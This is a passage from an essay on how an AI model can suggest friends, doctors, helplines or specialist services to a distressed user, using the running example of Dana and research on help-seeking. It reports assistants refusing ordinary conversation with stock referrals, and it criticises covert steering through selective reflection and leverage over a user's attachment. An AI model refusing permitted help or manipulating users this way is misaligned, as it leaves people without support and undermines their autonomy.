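Other trials suggest that regular calls matter. *Reducing Loneliness and Social Isolation Through the HELPeN Telephone-Call Program* (Hernández-López, García-González and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomized 119 older adults in Spain to ordinary care or to 36 weekly calls from nursing students. The calls reduced loneliness and depressive symptoms and increased perceived support, but did not improve sleep. In an earlier trial described in *Using information and communication technology learnings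 to alleviate social isolation*, ten weeks of calls made no reported difference to loneliness, but so many volunteers dropped out that many of the older people did not get regular calls.

A support line is the wrong main suggestion for someone who needs treatment or has an eviction date. It also makes little sense for a person whose friends are waiting to hear from her, unless she would find it easier to talk to a stranger first.

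### Doctors and therapists

A family doctor can check for physical causes of exhaustion or poor sleep, treat depression and refer the person to a specialist. For symptoms that are partly physical, a doctor is usually a better first suggestion than a therapist. Therapy is more useful when someone keeps getting into the same kind of trouble, or when distress has lasted long enough to disrupt daily life.

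Professional care can be expensive or slow. It is a poor first choice for someone who is lonely but otherwise coping, because they might wait two months for company that a friend could provide that weekend. If someone needs treatment, the assistant can suggest both a doctor and a friend, since the person will still need support while they wait.

Doctors can also be dismissive. Reavley and colleagues report that, among people in the Australian survey who said health professionals had treated them unfairly, 61.0% had found them dismissive or sceptical, and 69.5% named family doctors as the source. People see family doctors far more often than psychiatrists, so the second figure doesn't show that family doctors are worse. But it is a good reason for an assistant not to present a doctor's appointment as certain to help.

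### Debt, housing and abuse

Sometimes a user is distressed about a problem that a specialist could fix or at least reduce. A person who can't sleep because of an eviction notice may feel better after talking to a friend, but will still face eviction. A tenants' adviser or legal aid office might be able to challenge the notice. A nonprofit debt adviser can negotiate with creditors, and many charge little or nothing. In most of the United States, people can dial 211 for referrals to local help with rent, food and bills.

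Practical needs can come up in conversations that start about something else. The students in the trial by Kahlon and colleagues were only supposed to chat, but they passed on concerns to the meals charity 34 times, under a procedure that covered matters such as safety, food and money. An assistant also needs to recognize when sadness comes with a practical problem. If the problem has a deadline, the assistant should firmly recommend a specialist service first.

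A service that handles practical problems is the wrong choice if the practical problem isn't what is troubling the user. Dana mentioned a sofa, but she doesn't need a lawyer to divide the furniture unless the dispute gets much worse. Some companies that advertise debt relief charge high fees, so an assistant should name the kind of organization it means and not just tell the user to search for debt help.

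### When the obvious suggestion fails

Suggesting that someone in an abusive household talk to their partner or ask their family for support could put them in danger. Specialists also generally advise against couples counselling where there is abuse, because a partner may punish someone at home for what they say in the session. A domestic abuse service is a better suggestion, since its staff can help plan what to do and when. Before giving details, the assistant should ask whether anyone else can see the user's phone, because the person they fear may be able to read the conversation. If the danger is immediate, the rules for emergencies apply.

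Telling someone with no friends to "call a friend" is useless and probably hurtful. They may still have weaker ties, such as a cousin or a former colleague, and the replication by Clearer Thinking was about such acquaintances. If the user lacks these ties too, an assistant can suggest places where they would meet the same people every week, such as a class or a peer group. Charities in some areas also arrange regular calls from volunteers. These calls are closer than a warmline to what the Texas trial tested.

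People without health insurance may hear "see a therapist" as a reminder of what they can't afford. In the United States, they have a few more options than "nothing, a friend or going to the ER", which is how someone quoted in KFF Health News' *‘Warm’ Hotlines Deliver Help Before Mental Health Crisis Heats Up* describes the choice for people who struggle to get basic mental health services. Community health centers that receive federal funding adjust their fees to income, and some universities run cheap clinics where supervised trainees provide therapy. An assistant should suggest these before a free warmline, because a warmline can't treat depression.

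When someone has had a bad experience of care, the assistant should ask what happened. In *Barriers and facilitators of help-seeking among unemployed persons with mental health problems*, a man described staff who seemed to enjoy using mechanical restraints on patients. He might understandably take "please talk to a professional" as a threat. Someone whose doctor was merely brisk could try another doctor, but this man might prefer to start outside the medical system. Wildflower Alliance states that its phone line does no assessments and doesn't call the police or crisis services. That policy makes the line suitable for him but a poor choice for anyone who might need emergency help during the call.

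Finally, the service an assistant names may not exist where the user lives. An American warmline is of no use to someone in Nairobi, and 988 may not connect there. If the country isn't clear, the assistant should ask before giving a number. It can also use an international directory such as Find A Helpline, whose *Warmline Wellington* entry lists that New Zealand service as a non-crisis line. Where therapists are scarce, a local peer programme may be the most realistic option. *Youth peer-based mental health programmes and supports in low- and middle-income countries* found that peer counselling fairly consistently reduced depression among young people, although few of the results in the best trials were statistically significant.

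### Choosing for Dana

Dana has lost touch with her friends and wants to answer them, but can't face explaining. She is still going to work, and nothing suggests that she is afraid of her former partner. A friend is the best suggestion because she is missing contact with her friends. A therapist could also help with the breakup, but she might wait weeks for an appointment, and therapy wouldn't by itself put her back in touch with them.

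The assistant still has to help Dana choose which friend to contact. It doesn't know her friends, so it could ask whether there is one who wouldn't need the whole story straight away. A friend who has been through a bad breakup might be ideal, since they could also offer peer support. One who is equally close to her former partner would be a worse choice, because Dana might worry about what gets back to him. If she badly wants to talk at two in the morning and nobody is awake, 988 is available, but she would still have her friends to answer the next day.

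Suppose instead that all her friends were his friends first and have stopped messaging her. Suggesting that she reply to one of them would then be much less promising. An old friend from before the relationship would be worth asking about, and a breakup group would become a good option rather than a fallback.

If a user has missed work for a week and is sleeping three hours a night, the assistant should suggest a doctor first. A friend could still drive them to the appointment or keep them company until then.

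The answer changes most if her former partner was controlling and has started waiting outside her building. The weeks after a separation can be especially dangerous, so the assistant should suggest a domestic abuse service first, or the police if he is there now. Even a kind friend could be the wrong person to tell if that friend might accidentally reveal where she is staying.

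## Wording and timing the suggestion

Even if a friend would be glad to hear from Dana, suggesting that Dana contact her is a poor idea if the assistant does it at the wrong moment or sounds like a leaflet. Helpline volunteers and counsellors have worked on this problem for decades. They disagree sharply about what to do when a caller's life is in danger, but much less about how to talk to someone like Dana.

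### What helplines do

Samaritans is a charity whose volunteers answer a free phone line in the UK and Ireland at all hours. According to *Contact a Samaritan*, callers are the experts on their own lives, and the volunteers' advice or opinions "are not important". The charity warns that the phone line may not suit people who want advice, though they may get contact details for a specialist organisation. Samaritans takes this approach because it believes that people have a right to find their own solution and that telling them what to do takes responsibility away from them (*Our mission vision and values*).

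Samaritans' *What to do if you think someone is struggling*, a set of tips for the public, recommends asking "what's been going on for you this week?" instead of "have you had a bad week?", because the second question leads the person towards an answer. It also advises listeners to repeat things back to check that they have understood, and not to interrupt or offer a solution. Its advice about silences is harder for a chatbot to follow, because a chatbot has to reply whenever the user presses send, and the closest it can get to silence is a short reply.

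If someone makes 100 calls to Samaritans or spends 20 hours on the phone within 30 days, the charity limits their calls, and a member of staff talks to them about why they call so often and what other help might suit them better. Dana would pass 20 hours in three weeks if she spent an hour a night with the assistant. Samaritans sets the limit to keep its lines free, which is not a reason to limit a chatbot. But it is worth copying how the charity discusses the calls openly with the caller instead of leaving volunteers to drop hints.

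The US crisis line 988 has a different main purpose, preventing suicide. 988 Lifeline's *988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to ask about suicide whenever someone gets in touch. The supplemental guide, 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, recommends asking within about five minutes, or five to seven messages in a text chat, in case the person has already taken pills and needs help before the conversation can continue. The counsellor then listens to the person's story, fills in what is missing, works out a plan with them and, at the end, offers follow-up.

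If someone is at imminent risk, 988 counsellors must use the least invasive intervention that can keep the person safe. They start from what the caller wants and is able to do, and they consider alternatives such as a mobile crisis team before asking for police or an ambulance. As a last resort, they must send emergency services even if the caller objects. A supervisor reviews that decision afterwards, ideally within 72 hours.

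Trans Lifeline, a peer support line run by trans people, refuses to take that last step. Its *Why No Non-consensual Intervention?* says the line will call the authorities only if the caller asks it to, there is a credible threat to someone else, or child abuse law requires it. Trans Lifeline argues that emergency services can make its callers less safe because police may mistreat them, a visit may out a young caller to their parents as trans, and an ambulance or hospital bill can leave a poor caller homeless.

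Trans Lifeline also argues that the threat of intervention keeps people from calling at all. In its 2015 survey of about 800 trans people, about 70% had never called a suicide hotline, and more than half of those said they felt unsafe calling one in a crisis. About a quarter of respondents had dealt with police or emergency staff because of a crisis call. Only about 30% had ever called a hotline, so that figure probably includes calls to emergency numbers or calls by other people, and it doesn't measure how often hotlines send the police.

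Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) calls for an end to all non-consensual interventions. 988 Lifeline (2024) defends them, saying that its primary mission is to prevent suicide, so it has to act when someone has made an attempt or is about to, and the counsellor and caller can't agree on a less invasive plan. Samaritans takes a position in between. It may call an ambulance for a caller who seems incapable of making rational decisions, and it applies the same test when deciding whether to tell anyone else what an adult has said. Samaritans says it handled 3,790 concerns about callers' safety in 2023–24 and made 1,198 referrals to outside bodies such as the ambulance service or police.

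Before overriding a caller, 988 considers how close the danger is, Samaritans mainly considers whether the caller can still decide, and Trans Lifeline considers whether the caller has asked. None of these documents compares how many callers survive under each rule, so they don't settle the dispute.

Dana is in no danger, and all three would leave the decision about her friends to her. But their disagreement affects how an assistant should mention a crisis line. One of the questions Trans Lifeline hears most often is "Are you going to call someone if I tell you how I'm feeling?", and it reports that even callers with nothing urgent to discuss want an answer before they will talk. If an assistant suggests 988 to someone who is awake at two in the morning and badly needs to talk to someone, it should add that the counsellor will ask about suicide, and that 988 can send emergency services without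 consent if it believes a life is in immediate danger. Knowing this before they call will reassure some users and lead others to prefer a different line.

### Motivational interviewing, step by step

Dana came to the assistant for practical help and still wants it, so listening alone would not be enough. Motivational interviewing is a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. In *Motivational Interviewing in Health Care*, Rollnick, Miller and Butler (2023) describe it as guiding, a middle position between following, where the listener lets the person lead, and directing, where an expert says what to do. They compare it to a mountain guide who offers advice along the way.

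Motivational interviewing begins with resisting the "righting reflex", the urge to fix a problem as soon as one hears it. In one example, a doctor urges a patient to get a COVID vaccine because it will protect the community, and the patient replies that drug companies only want profits. The doctor says many people are dying, and the patient answers that people die of flu every year too. Each argument gives the patient something to argue against. If an assistant assured Dana that her friends would understand, she could similarly reply that it has never met them. Samaritans gives related advice to people supporting someone who feels suicidal: accept the person's emotions without trying to fix them.

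Next, the counsellor asks what the person has already tried. SAMHSA, the US government's agency for substance use and mental health, teaches counsellors to treat clients as the experts on what works for them. Its guide *Enhancing Motivation for Change in Substance Use Disorder Treatment* (2019) tells counsellors that "you probably don't have the best ideas for any particular client". An assistant could ask Dana what happens when she tries to answer her friends. If she has typed and deleted six apologies, she needs different help from someone who hasn't dared to open the messages.

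SAMHSA prefers open questions and suggests following each one with at least two reflections, because a string of questions feels like an interrogation. A reflection is a guess at what someone means. If a client says "I drink because I am lonely", the counsellor might answer, "You drink because it is hard for you to make friends," and wait to be corrected. Closed questions are sometimes useful too. "Who have you told about this?" is more open than "Does anyone else know?", but it implies there is somebody, which could hurt a person who has told no one.

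The counsellor then asks for permission before giving any information or advice, which NREPP's *Motivational Interviewing* lists as a standard element of the method. Rollnick and colleagues suggest the wording "May I ask your permission to raise the subject of this vaccination". The person must have a real chance to say no, so an assistant that writes "Can I share a thought?" should either wait for an answer before sharing it or make clear that the topic is optional. It doesn't need permission if the user has just asked for advice.

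If the person agrees, the counsellor offers the information without insisting on it. For Dana, the information might be the single fact that a message would probably be more welcome than she expects. Telling her that her friends will be delighted would invite an argument.

Finally, the counsellor asks what the person thinks of the advice. SAMHSA suggests "How was that for you to hear?" to check how a client took a remark about their strengths, and the question works just as well after advice. "Does that fit your friends, or not really?" sounds more natural in a chat. It also lets Dana explain why the idea won't work, which is information the assistant needs before it suggests anything else.

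Not everyone needs every step. SAMHSA lists several things people say when they are moving towards a change, including that they want it, need it and are able to do it. Dana already sees the need to answer her friends but doubts she can face it, so giving her more reasons wouldn't help. A 2012 review, *Motivational Interviewing*, reports that the method seems most effective with people who resist change at first and may be counterproductive with people who are already highly motivated. If Dana wrote that she had decided to text a friend tonight, the assistant should just help her do it.

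Reflective listening can also be used to steer people. SAMHSA describes it partly as a way to selectively reinforce what clients say in favour of change. An assistant could covertly steer Dana by echoing every remark about missing her friends and ignoring every remark about wanting to be alone. It can avoid this by reflecting both, as in "You miss them, and you also can't stand the thought of being asked about it," and by saying when it is about to make a suggestion.

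### Evidence that pushing backfires

The best-known evidence comes from a small trial, *Enhancing motivation for change in problem drinking* (1993), led by William Miller, a founder of motivational interviewing. The researchers offered 42 problem drinkers a two-session check-up on their drinking and randomly assigned them to a directive, confrontational counsellor, a client-centred one or a waiting list. They coded the counsellors' behaviour from audiotapes and confirmed that the two styles differed.

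Clients resisted the confrontational style significantly more, and those who resisted more had worse outcomes a year later. The more a counsellor confronted a client, the more that client was drinking after a year, with a correlation of 0.65, which is very strong for a study of counselling. But the two styles did not differ in their overall effect on drinking, which fell by 57% within six weeks and stayed down.

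People often conclude more from these results than they support. Because the researchers randomized the style, we can reasonably conclude that confrontation caused the extra resistance. They did not randomize how much each counsellor confronted each client, so the correlation could partly run the other way, with counsellors pressing hardest on the people who were least willing to stop. With 42 people at most, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.8. If confrontation by itself made people drink much more, we would also expect the confrontational group to have done worse overall, but it did not do detectably worse.

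In a later analysis of more than 200 randomized trials, cited by SAMHSA, Miller and his colleague Stephen Rollnick found motivational interviewing effective for substance use disorders. SAMHSA also mentions good results for exercise and taking medication, and reports that clients who argue more against change during sessions tend to do worse. This last finding is hard to interpret, since people who are not ready to stop drinking would probably argue more and drink more whatever the counsellor did.

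It is uncertain how far this applies to Dana, partly because confrontation in addiction treatment could be brutal. *Confrontation in Addiction Treatment* (2007) retells a newspaper account of an executive whose employer called a surprise meeting, surrounded him with critical colleagues and threatened to fire him. When he tried to deny having a drinking problem, the company's medical director told him to shut up and listen. "You might want to talk to a friend" is nothing like that, so it would be a mistake to expect the same reaction.

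The aim is different too, because a counsellor who treats heavy drinking usually has a clear result in mind, whereas it isn't certain that answering a particular friend would be good for Dana. Wanting to change is also different from wanting treatment. *Motivation for Change and Alcoholism Treatment* points out that many patients enter treatment because other people pressed them to and may not be ready to drink less. Someone can badly want to feel better without wanting to see a therapist, so an assistant that hears "I can't go on feeling this tired" shouldn't assume that the person is asking for a referral.

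The research on resistance therefore gives an assistant a good reason not to argue with users, but it offers little evidence about how they react to a gentle suggestion. Asking people whom an assistant has referred elsewhere is a better way to find out.

### How referrals from assistants come across

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied refusals, in which an assistant declines to engage with a request in the way the user expected and often ends by advising them to contact a professional or a crisis line. In August 2025 they surveyed 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used AI for mental health support and 21 were professionals, mostly therapists, psychologists and psychiatrists. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals for 40 to 60 minutes each.

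Survey participants rated the psychological impact of refusals in scenarios based on news stories and Reddit posts. The scale ran from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), with 4 as neutral. Users gave an average rating of 3.64 and professionals 4.07. On average, the two groups together rated the effect as slightly harmful in the first few hours (3.49) and about neutral over days or months (4.07).

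The gap between users and professionals is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance in groups this small. Users also rated scenarios that matched their own use of AI, while professionals rated randomly chosen ones. Only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that professionals and users disagree.

The interviews are more useful because they show what people objected to. One man over 65 was chatting with the assistant about how a single drink now made him tired when it replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He felt "infantilized" and explained, "I also have a telephone. So you don't need to tell me that." He also began to wonder what would happen to the information he had shared, since the assistant no longer seemed to be on his side. A disabled woman found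 that advice to take a walk or enjoy nature ignored her circumstances and could add to her distress.

One man was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to get help, but later said it had done the right thing. He lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre. 988 was hardly an option for the disabled woman, because she worried about privacy and about police turning up for a welfare check. Whether a referral is useful can depend on circumstances that an assistant won't know about unless it asks.

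The professionals generally supported referring people to human care, because nobody can predict how a distressed user will interpret anything else the assistant writes. But one therapist said that giving only a crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them". Another believed that someone who already felt hopeless would conclude that even the AI didn't want to help.

Users and professionals both wanted suggestions tailored to the person. The therapist who worried about hanging up proposed asking which of two crisis services the user would be more likely to use, since choosing might get them to act and would remind them that the decision was theirs. Several people wanted assistants to find local services. The woman who considered it an invasion when 988 checked her location also praised AI for finding every resource in a city "if you prompt it". These views are consistent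 because she had asked for the AI search but not for the location check.

A doctoral student who also sees clients suggested that an assistant could ask people whom they had called and, if they had called nobody, tell them to pause and call someone. The idea relies on people's dislike of disappointing others. It might produce some calls, but it seems unwise because it would use a person's attachment to the assistant as leverage and give anyone who hadn't called a reason to lie or stay away.

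Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios lean towards bad experiences and that all participants lived in the United States and had chosen to take part. A bigger problem for Dana is that the study is about refusals. The man with the telephone got a referral instead of a conversation, so we can't tell how much he minded the mention of a doctor and how much he minded being turned away. He might have been happy with an assistant that discussed ageing and alcohol with him, then added that new tiredness can be worth mentioning at a check-up. The research supports separating the suggestion to see a doctor from a refusal to help, but it didn't test a suggestion that came with help.

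### Order, timing and detail

The assistant should respond to the problem first. Counsellors on 988 connect and listen before they plan, and people in the interviews resented referrals that replaced an answer. If Dana describes a horrible evening, the assistant should say something about the evening before it mentions anyone else. The order changes when something can't wait. It makes sense for 988 to ask about suicide within minutes. Likewise, if someone describes chest pain or is about to miss a deadline, the assistant should mention the doctor or the deadline early in its reply.

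The middle of a conversation is usually a better time to suggest human contact than the end. A suggestion in the last line of a long reply, just above "take care", sounds like a goodbye and leaves no time to find out whether the idea fits. The beginning is usually too early because the user hasn't finished explaining. Often the assistant only needs to let the user describe the problem, and check that it has understood, before making the suggestion.

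Sometimes it is better still to leave the suggestion for another day. In *Motivational Interviewing in Health Care*, Christopher Butler, a doctor, recalls a patient who came to a busy clinic smelling of alcohol. He examined her, took blood and arranged another visit, but didn't mention her drinking. As she left, he told her, "I am going to see you through this over the next few weeks." When she returned, she had stopped drinking, and she thanked him for those words. Textbooks tend to include cases that went well, so this one doesn't show how often waiting works. But Butler could wait because he knew the patient was due back, and an assistant can wait with Dana, who returns every night, for the same reason.

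The time of day also matters. At one in the morning, a user can't ring a friend without waking them, so the assistant could ask whether she would like to think about it tomorrow. Suggesting a call she can't make until morning would give her something else to worry about overnight.

A suggestion should be specific enough to act on. If the user has mentioned a friend by name, the assistant can use the name, and if the user has explained what is stopping them, it can address that. It shouldn't make a suggestion specific by guessing, for example by inventing a clinic's opening hours or assuming that a sister lives nearby. It is better to say, "I don't know whether your doctor offers this, but the receptionist would."

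One option is usually enough, and two can help if the user could realistically take either. Offering a choice shows that the decision is theirs, but a list of six services makes an exhausted person sort through them. This is a judgement, since no experiment described here compared one option with two or six. The assistant should give a full list when users ask for one.

The assistant also has to make clear that the conversation can continue. Trans Lifeline objects that automatic intervention amounts to handing callers to someone else, which in its experience they generally don't want. An assistant can keep the conversation open by ending its message with something the user can answer. It doesn't need to promise to always be there, and such a promise could encourage the nightly habit that made the suggestion reasonable.

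Finally, a suggestion should match the tone of the rest of the conversation while still being openly a suggestion. The disabled woman in the interviews preferred a blunt refusal to a gentle one because she had learned to spot stock phrases in otherwise friendly paragraphs and felt they spoiled the voice she was used to. "It sounds like you're carrying a lot" can become a stock phrase if an assistant uses it every night.

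### One reply, rewritten

Suppose Dana writes to the assistant at half past midnight, and it has not yet suggested anything about her friends. She says she slept four hours last night and has spent the evening rereading her former partner's old messages, which makes her feel pathetic. Her friend Ruth has texted again, but Dana hasn't opened the text because then she would have to explain everything. The left column shows a poor reply line by line, with the new reply in the middle column.

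| Poor reply | Rewritten reply | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry you're going through this. Breakups can be incredibly difficult." | "Four hours' sleep and a whole evening of his old messages sounds rough. Plenty of people reread them, and it doesn't make you pathetic." | The original would fit any breakup. The new line responds to what she wrote, including the word that probably hurts most. |
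| "As an AI, I can't replace human connection or professional support." | (Cut) | She didn't ask it to replace anyone. Straight after a confession, a disclaimer sounds like backing away. |
| "Staying connected to others is an important part of healing." | "It sounds as if the hard part is the explaining, more than Ruth herself." | She has given no sign of doubting that friends matter. A guess about the obstacle is more useful, and she can correct it. |
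| "Consider contacting a friend, a family member, a therapist, your doctor or 988." | "Would you like to think about how you could answer her without explaining?" | One named friend replaces five options, and the assistant asks before it advises. |
| "A walk outside and less screen time before bed can also help." | (Cut) | It is after midnight, and this is advice she has probably heard many times. |
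| "Take care of yourself, and please reach out to someone today." | "Or we can leave Ruth for tonight and just talk." | The original closes the conversation with an instruction. The new line lets her decline and keep talking. |

The new reply is slightly shorter than the old one, although it contains more about Dana. Her sleep is getting bad enough to ask about, but a second question would distract from the one about Ruth. The assistant can ask in its next message how many nights have been like this.

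The line about explaining is the riskiest because it interprets her. But it stays close to her own words, and "it sounds as if" marks it as a guess. A bolder guess, such as that she is ashamed of having been left, might feel intrusive even if it were right.

The assistant doesn't offer Dana wording for a text yet, because she hasn't said whether she wants to answer Ruth. If she says yes, it can suggest that a short apology would be enough for now and ask whether Ruth would accept that. Dana might instead reply that Ruth is the problem, because Ruth introduced them and still has dinner with him every week. The assistant would then know it had picked the wrong friend before Dana had sent her anything.

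## Helping the person make contact

Suppose Dana says yes, she would like to answer Ruth. She has known for weeks that she ought to answer her friends but still hasn't replied to any of them. Researchers who study help-seeking separate attitudes (whether someone thinks getting help is a good idea), intentions (whether they plan to get it) and behaviour (whether they do). Attitudes are much easier to change than behaviour.

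### Why good intentions often lead nowhere

*A systematic review of help-seeking interventions* (Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues, 2012) found six randomized trials of programmes meant to get people to seek professional help for depression, anxiety or general distress. Most of the programmes taught people about mental illness and its treatment. In most of the trials, this teaching improved attitudes to seeking help by 0.12 to 0.53 standard deviations, but its effects on whether people sought help were close to zero (−0.01 and 0.02).

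In one of the six trials, researchers emailed e-cards about depression and sources of help to Australians aged 19 to 24. Six weeks later, the recipients rated professional help as more useful than a comparison group did, by 0.53 standard deviations, but their intentions to seek it had hardly changed (0.03) and they were no more likely to have sought it (−0.02). The best result for behaviour (0.24) came from an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, but the researchers counted using self-help books as seeking treatment.

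Results were better for some people once more trials were available. *Effectiveness of interventions to promote help-seeking for mental health problems* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) combined 98 studies with 69,208 participants. The programmes increased the use of professional help among people who had mental health problems or were at risk of them, but not among children, adolescents or the general public. That makes sense, because someone who is well has no reason to see a therapist. Xu and colleagues found no evidence that the programmes led people to seek more informal help, such as from friends and relatives, which is the kind Dana needs.

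*Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors* (Bora, Biswal and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 54 randomized trials published after 2016. Attitudes improved in 10 of the 12 trials that targeted them, intentions in 19 of 26, and behaviour in 16 of 29. This tally is crude, because it counts a huge trial with a trivial effect as a success and may count a small trial with a useful effect as a failure. But 16 successes are too many to be luck, so the 2012 conclusion that interventions don't change behaviour is out of date. One successful programme, for 103 refugee men, led participants to use about 0.7 more sources of help, including friends and family, than a comparison group.

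People in danger often don't act on a phone number either. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) note in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people shown crisis line information while searching online about suicide call. Some of those searchers are presumably writing an essay or worried about somebody else, so the share who ignore a number they need is probably smaller than it looks. Still, showing the number again is unlikely to help someone who has read it and has a reason not to call.

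### Asking what stops people

The best-known attempt to find out why people ignore crisis services, and to get more people to use them, took place in 2017 on Koko, an app where people post about stressful situations and help one another see them differently. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock studied 1,580 users whose posts had been classified as signs of a crisis by the app's software, with help from human moderators. Everyone saw a list of crisis services, and the 805 people in the control group received only that list.

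The app asked the other 775, "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" Only 21.8% of those who later answered a follow-up survey had chosen "very likely", and they carried on as usual. The rest saw a list of reasons for not using the services, which the researchers had compiled from earlier users' accounts. The most common choice was "I just want to chat" (53.1%), followed by not wanting the police called (42.5%), having thoughts that were too intense (30.7%), not trusting professionals (19.7%) and not having a phone (13.7%). Tapping a reason brought up a few sentences that treated the worry as understandable and corrected any misconception behind it. Someone worried about the police being called, for example, read that helplines send emergency services in fewer than 1% of cases.

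Several hours later, the app asked whether people had tried any of the services. Among those who answered, 48.9% of the group with the extra questions said yes, compared with 39.8% of the control group. That is one additional person for every 11 who got the intervention, but only 41.3% of participants answered. If none of the others had used a service, the figures would be 20.5% and 16.1%, or one additional person for every 23.

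The effect on reluctant users may have been larger than the headline figure, since willing users never saw the menu. Among reluctant users in the treated group, 43.3% reported using a service. If the control group had the same share of willing users, and they used services at the same rate as those in the treated group, only about 32% of its reluctant users reported using one.

These numbers are entirely self-reported. Forty percent is a high share of people to have contacted a crisis service within hours of seeing a list, and some may have counted opening a link as trying the service. Among participants who had told the app they weren't in crisis, 40.7% later said they had used a crisis service. Jaroszewski and colleagues take this as a sign that some of the denials were untrue, but it could equally mean that the follow-up answers were imprecise. Imprecise answers alone wouldn't explain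 why the two groups differed, but people who had just been asked to be honest about their plans may have felt more pressure to say they had followed through. One of the researchers, Robert Morris, also co-founded Koko, a for-profit company.

It isn't clear which part of the intervention worked, if any did. Neither the reason people chose nor the number of messages they read predicted whether they used a service. The researchers acknowledge that the opening question might have been enough by itself.

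Morris also worked on *Improving Uptake of Mental Health Crisis Resources* (Cohen, Dobias and colleagues, 2023), a randomized test of a single-session intervention built into social media. Many platforms automatically show a hotline to anyone who posts or searches for words such as "suicide", but the team noted that little research had examined whether young people use it.

A Dutch trial is more informative because it recorded what people clicked. Each month, about 3,800 people complete an anonymous self-test on the website of 113, the national suicide prevention helpline. Around 70% of them report severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline. The trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024), enrolled 1,222 visitors who had severe suicidal thoughts and were not very likely to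 make contact. They said what was holding them back. Half then read the usual advice, and the other half read a message tailored to their answer, with quotes from someone who had sought help and from two counsellors.

The tailored message did not produce more clicks. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who read it followed a direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who got the usual advice. The results are compatible with a click rate anywhere from about nine percentage points lower to about four higher. People who read the tailored message said they were more likely to contact the helpline later (2.78 against 2.55 on a five-point scale). The helpline is anonymous, so nobody knows whether they did. This repeats the earlier pattern of people reporting stronger intentions without a measured improvement in behaviour.

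The two trials may have had different results because they addressed different obstacles. The Dutch visitors' most common reason for not making contact was that their problems weren't serious enough. Koko users had often given a similar reason, that they weren't really in danger and could cope alone, but Jaroszewski and colleagues left it off the menu because they couldn't know that it was mistaken. Two sentences might correct the factual belief behind a fear of the police, but a person's feeling that they don't deserve other people's time doesn't rest on such a belief.

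The Dutch trial also asked both groups what was stopping them, so it tested only the tailored text and could not show whether being asked helps. Both groups finished on a page with just two buttons, one to leave and one to reach the helpline. At least 22% of the people in the trial clicked the helpline button, even if everyone who dropped out is counted as not clicking. That is more than twice the usual share who visit the contact page. The comparison is only suggestive, because study volunteers may be unusually willing to make contact and the two pages differ. But it fits the idea that a question and a short route to the helpline help more people make contact than a well-written paragraph does.

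An assistant can ask in one sentence what is stopping the person from making contact, and learn from the answer whether it can fix the problem. Assistants seldom ask, even when the subject is suicide, where Nepal and colleagues found the question in only 2.0% of replies that urged users to get help. Dana has already said that having to explain herself is what stops her, and she can avoid that by sending a text that doesn't explain anything.

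### From a phone number to a warm handoff

Someone given a service's phone number still has to find a private moment, call, wait and describe the problem to a stranger, and may then learn that the service doesn't cover their area. In a warm handoff, the person making the referral helps with some of this. A doctor might walk a patient down the corridor to meet the counsellor, or a nurse might make the call while the patient is in the room.

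This kind of help had large effects in some of the trials that Bora and colleagues reviewed. In one, dedicated primary care staff worked with 266 patients who had substance use disorders. They used motivational interviewing and then helped with appointments, transport and the choice of treatment. Patients who got this help started treatment at 4.59 times the rate of those who didn't. In another, American high schools screened 12,909 students and connected those who screened positive directly to a support programme, which made students about four times as likely to start using a service.

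In schools in India, a lay counsellor gave adolescents a single classroom session about mental health. Students could then see the counsellor at school by walking in, leaving a note in a box outside the door or asking a teacher to refer them. The session raised the odds of a referral 111-fold, with a plausible range from 36 to 349. A ratio that big usually means that hardly anyone in the comparison group was referred, so it is a poor guide to how many students came forward after the session.

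Phone conversations can also help. Researchers called military service members and veterans who were at risk of suicide and not in treatment, and spent one session discussing their beliefs about treatment and the practical obstacles to it. A month later, their odds of having started treatment were 2.5 times as high as in the comparison group. By twelve months the ratio had fallen to 1.4, perhaps because some people in the comparison group had started treatment on their own.

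Warm handoffs don't always work, and the evidence for them is less direct than these figures suggest. Only four of the ten trials in healthcare settings succeeded in changing behaviour, the lowest share of any setting in the review. The successful programmes also had one person provide several kinds of help, such as listening, motivating, booking the appointment and arranging the lift, so nobody can say which of these mattered. The trials relied on people who worked in the building or could ring back, and who knew the service they were recommending. A chatbot has none of these advantages, so we can't infer from the results how many users would follow through if it helped them fill in a form.

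The closest precedent is a chatbot that replaces a referral form. In England, people can refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies without seeing a doctor, usually through a web page. The chatbot, built by the British company Limbic, asks about symptoms, collects what the clinic needs and submits the referral. In 2024 Johanna Habicht and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* on about 129,000 people at 28 services. Referrals rose by 15% at services that adopted the chatbot, with larger increases among non-binary people and ethnic minorities, and by 6% at matched services that kept their usual methods.

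Nobody randomly assigned services to use the chatbot, and those that bought it may also have been trying to attract patients in other ways. Several of the researchers worked for Limbic. A referral is also only the start of treatment, and anyone who opened the chatbot had already gone to a therapy service's website, which many people who confide in a general assistant have not done. The company has since studied a generative AI tool for patients already in group therapy. Those who used it attended more sessions, but that study wasn't randomized either. Limbic's results therefore give reasonable support for making forms easier, but they are weak evidence that a conversation with an assistant will turn reluctant people into patients.

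### An app that sends students to other people

Flourish, an app for students, tries to encourage contact with friends and classmates rather than clinics. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how the student feels, talks it over and then recommends an activity. Some of the activities are solitary, such as journaling or walking in nature, and others involve people, such as complimenting someone or having a meaningful conversation.

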